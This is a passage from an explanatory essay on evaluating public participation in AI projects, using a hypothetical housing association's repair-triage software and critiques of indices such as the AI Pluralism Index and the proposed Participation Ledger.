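Counting who spoke also helps evaluators notice when other people have spoken in place of those affected. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, people who don't receive benefits overestimate how much recipients trust AI, even when researchers reward them for accurate estimates. A well-meaning panel of people who don't receive benefits could therefore approve a welfare algorithm in the mistaken belief that recipients would too.

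For participation, an evaluator should record the stage of each activity, what people did, and which decisions were still open at the time. Ajmani and colleagues add that people first need enough information to decide whether to take part, then a free choice, and only then the capacity to shape the result. The evidence to look for depends on the kind of participation. In Mushkani's atlas, it includes workshop reports where people designed something together, appeal channels where they oversee a system, and licence terms where they control data.

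Evaluators can find evidence of influence by tracing a proposal from what a participant said, through the organisers' record and the decision, to the change developers made. Meaning can shift at any of these steps. Huang and colleagues reworded some of the public's statements for Anthropic's experiment, mostly harmlessly. For example, "Never sexually harass" became a full sentence about the AI. OpenAI had to infer rules from people's rankings, and tried both a researcher's interpretation and an automated method. In one conversation, the researcher concluded that participants would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. Outsiders can check such interpretations only if organisers keep the original words.

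The organisers should then publish what happened to each proposal and why. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) makes this a condition of credit in the AI Pluralism Index, which scores organisations that make general-purpose AI. A survey with no published response earns no credit, but a rejection with reasons can. The index is therefore better at detecting whether organisers answered people than whether people had power. An evaluator should note separately who could overrule whom, and whether participants could stop the project.

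A careless definition can erase this difference. *SCOR* (Torkestani and Mansouri, 2025), a proposed framework that nobody had yet piloted, suggests measuring the share of stakeholders' recommendations that organisers have "either implemented or formally addressed". A company would score 100 per cent on this measure even if it rejected every recommendation, as long as it replied formally to each one.

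For equity, the evaluator compares benefits, errors, pay and burdens across groups, and compares each with a baseline, often whatever the system replaced. Smart Check looks bad next to a perfect screening process, but less so next to Amsterdam's caseworkers, who were also biased.

### A worked example: sorting repair requests

A hypothetical housing association has 10,000 tenants, 2,000 of whom speak little English. It buys software to read repair requests and mark the urgent ones, a job staff had done by hand. Before switching it on, the association invites 1,000 tenants to three meetings.

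| | Fluent English | Little English | Little English, share of total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20 |
| Invited | 800 | 200 | 20 |
| Present | 36 | 4 | 10 |
| Heard | 30 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose a project invites people from each group in the right proportions, but writes the invitations in English and provides no interpreter at the meetings. An evaluator who checked only the proportions would miss both language barriers.

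The meetings took place after the association had bought the software. Tenants could discuss the online form and the text messages, but the association had already settled what counted as urgent and whether to use the software at all. Tenants made 25 proposals. Of the 19 about the form and messages, the association adopted 12, rejected five with reasons and ignored two. The other six concerned urgency, such as treating a broken boiler as urgent if there is a baby in the home. The association rejected all six, explaining that the supplier had fixed the categories.

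The next table compares the six months before the launch with the six months after. Tenants made 1,000 urgent requests in each period.

| | Fluent English, before | Fluent English, after | Little English, before | Little English, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent requests missed | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 24 of 200 (12%) | 36 of 200 (18%) |
| Average wait for an urgent repair | 4 days | 3 days | 5 days | 7 days |
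| Time to report a fault | 10 minutes | 6 minutes | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |

The association could truthfully announce that missed requests had fallen by 27 per cent, from 104 to 76, even though the software now misses nearly one in five urgent requests from tenants with little English, up from about one in eight. These tenants also bore more of the burden of taking part. Every tenant at the meetings received £30, but the four with little English brought relatives to interpret, whom the association didn't pay.

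These figures need some care because staff would find the missed requests only by rechecking a sample of those the software had marked as routine. A cold winter might also have changed the kinds of faults people reported. The association could have controlled for the weather by launching the software on half its estates first and comparing the two halves over the same months.

Suppose the association reports a single "stakeholder engagement" score of 95, the average of four percentages. It filled all 40 places (100), held all three meetings (100), answered 23 of the 25 proposals (92), and got a satisfaction rating of 88 from the people who came. Nobody could tell from the score that tenants had no say over urgency, or that the software had made repairs slower for a fifth of them. Adding a fifth component for equity wouldn't help much. Even if the association gave itself zero for equity, the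 average would be 76, which many organisations would treat as a pass.

Real indices have the same problem. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) gives each country a single score from 0 to 1 that combines three things: whether the government consulted civil society organisations on AI policy, whether the policy provides for their continuing involvement, and whether any mechanism for that involvement is working. A middling score could mean that the government consulted once and stopped, or that it has a good policy but doesn't follow it.

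The AI Pluralism Index averages four scores, for participatory governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability. A company with 0.8 for transparency and zero for the rest gets 0.2, the same as a company with 0.2 for each. Mushkani found that some organisations in the 2025 pilot earned most of their credit from transparency. The index publishes the separate scores, and Mushkani advises buyers to set a minimum for each one. The index also counts publishing test results broken down by group as evidence of inclusivity, so a company could earn credit even if its results show a large gap between groups.

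How evaluators treat missing evidence can also change a score. Suppose they find evidence on four of ten indicators, and those four average 0.5. The project scores 0.5 if they ignore the other six, 0.2 if they count them as zero, and 0.8 if they count them as perfect. Mushkani recommends publishing all three scores, along with the share of indicators that have evidence. In the pilot, that share was highest for OpenAI, at about 40 per cent, and the median was about 18 per cent.

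### What the participation is for

A low level of influence isn't a failure if the organisers wanted help with a narrow task and said so. Birhane and colleagues describe three purposes of participation, which can overlap.

One purpose of participation is to improve an algorithm's performance, usually through fixed tasks such as labelling or cleaning data. Participants may bring knowledge the developers lack. In one project, researchers hired young people who had been involved with gangs to interpret Twitter posts that outsiders might misread. But participants who do such tasks seldom see the whole system or have any say over its use.

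Another purpose is to improve the design process through focus groups, user feedback or shared design work. This can benefit both the company and its customers, who get a product that suits them better. But the company still sets the boundaries, and participants usually can't question whether the product should exist.

Birhane and colleagues describe "collective exploration", in which a community starts from its own needs and may drop the technology altogether. Taking part is a goal in itself, and any product is incidental. Their example is the Māori language project. They say this approach is rare in AI, where researchers prize speed, accuracy and beating earlier results.

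The Data Cards Playbook belongs mainly to the first kind. Its templates and instructions help a team identify the people with an interest in a dataset, work out who will read its documentation, and then write, test and revise that documentation. Birhane and colleagues think these activities can also prompt useful criticism and build trust. A fair evaluator would check whether outsiders understand the dataset better afterwards, and wouldn't mark the Playbook down for not handing over control of the dataset. But a company shouldn't cite a Playbook session as proof that the public had a say in its product.

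Birhane and colleagues also offer 17 questions to help organisers reflect, and warn against treating them as an exhaustive checklist. These are the most useful for finding out how much was really open:

- How can participants question whether the tool should exist?
- Can they refuse or withdraw without harm to themselves or their community?
- Can they change decisions from earlier phases?
- Could the team change its data sources and collect the data again because of what they say?
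- Could the team change how it plans to test for harm?
- What will the team do about differences in power among the participants?

The housing association would have no good answer to the first or third question, and the last would have drawn attention to the missing interpreter. None of the 17 questions directly covers whether the finished system is fair to people who didn't take part, so an evaluator still needs results for each group.

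### The Participation Ledger

Organisers often answer such questions once, in a report that nobody updates when the system changes. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a permanent record, the Participation Ledger, that software can read and outsiders can audit.

At a planning workshop, residents use an image generator to picture a waterfront promenade. The images repeatedly lack continuous paths for wheelchairs. A facilitator enters the prompt and the residents' concern in the ledger, along with the evidence record: who contributed and in what role, what they consented to, how much they were paid, and how others may reuse their contribution. Developers then change the prompt template and add a rule requiring ramps and unbroken paths. They link this change to the residents' entry so an auditor can trace the concern to the fix.

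The developers also link the change to a repeatable test of fixed prompts and the residents' criteria for scoring the images. The first version of the model passes, but a later update fails, which an ordinary workshop report would not reveal. An authorised community representative can then issue a "capability voucher" to pause image generation until the developers fix the model and it passes again. The people who contributed the test earn credits for catching the fault, and the organisation can convert those credits into payment.

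A voucher works only where an organisation has agreed to obey it. A city could write vouchers into its contract with a supplier or build them into its own release process, but residents couldn't use one to make a distant AI company withdraw a model. The ledger also records which contributions the developers say led to a change. Each entry carries a digital fingerprint, so auditors can detect later tampering, but they may not notice a contribution that the developers never linked to a change.

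Mushkani has tested only small parts of this. One check confirmed that sample entries fit the ledger's format. The other compared the public documents of four urban AI projects with the ledger's requirements:

| Information required | Clearly reported | Partly reported | Not specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| How organisers recruited people | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Participants' and intermediaries' roles | 0 | 4 | 0 |
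| Consent and privacy | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Pay | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Links from contributions to changes | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Even Mushkani, who has a strong interest in participation and co-wrote papers on at least three of these projects, hadn't published a full record linking contributions to changes. But missing documents don't prove that nobody was paid or heard. No public body has yet used the ledger over time, so the vouchers, credits and tests remain proposals. There is no evidence that they give people more influence.

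### Objections to measurement

Influence is hard to attribute, but organisers can reduce the doubt by writing down their plans before they consult anyone. If the housing association's earlier plans already included five of the 12 changes it later adopted, tenants can take credit for at most seven. Staff might still have thought of some of those seven by themselves later, so it is better to report "changed after tenants asked" than to claim a cause without evidence.

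Birhane and colleagues point out that some benefits are gradual and intangible, such as confidence, new skills and stronger ties between people. A cost-benefit analysis that leaves these out may make participation look wasteful. Some can be measured roughly, as when Masakhane asked members whether they had found mentors. Interviews can cover others, and for any that remain, an evaluator can write "not measured" instead of entering a zero.

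Organisations can also game any measure that affects their reputation. The housing association could raise its adoption rate by asking tenants what colour the form should be and adopting their suggestions. Mushkani accepts that companies could publish documents for the index without changing what they do, and that people could submit poor tests to the ledger to collect credits. Random audits and limits on credits would help. Reporting adoption separately for minor and major decisions would also help, because an organisation couldn't raise its rate for major decisions by adopting suggestions about minor ones.

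Keeping records takes time, and small groups have the least of it. If a volunteer project with five members had to fill in the same forms as a multinational, it might give up on participation or on the whole project. The heaviest duties should therefore fall on organisations whose systems can deprive people of money, care or liberty. Torkestani and Mansouri suggest lighter requirements for small firms, and ethics boards that several firms pay for together. A volunteer group could manage with one page listing who came, what was open, what changed and what the group doesn't know.

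Detailed records can also expose people. Only one tenant who speaks little English commented at the housing meetings, so publishing the comments by language would identify that person. The association could report the number of such tenants as "fewer than five" and let an independent auditor see the full records. Mushkani also warns that organisations could use a ledger to track or punish dissenters, and allows contributors to use pseudonyms.

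To judge whether limited participation is better than none, an evaluator should ask what people would have had otherwise. The tenants' 12 changes may well have made faults quicker to report for most people. But if the association had abolished an elected tenants' committee because the meetings now counted as consultation, tenants would have lost influence by taking part.

### When consultation is enough

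Consultation is often enough for decisions that are minor or easy to reverse, such as the wording of a form. It can also be enough when the final decision properly belongs to someone else, such as an elected council that voters can remove. Consultation alone is much harder to justify when people can't avoid a system and could lose their income or home because of a mistake.

Organisers should tell people at the start what they can change, as Amsterdam's later guidance advises, and publish a response afterwards. They shouldn't describe attendance as approval. OpenAI called its 2025 exercise "public input" and listed its limits. This was more accurate than the wording of Anthropic's 2023 survey, which promised people a part in decisions.

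The housing association could write: "Forty tenants advised us on the repair form, and we adopted 12 of their suggestions. We decided what counts as urgent, and tenants could not stop us using the software. It misses urgent requests from tenants who speak little English more often than our staff did."
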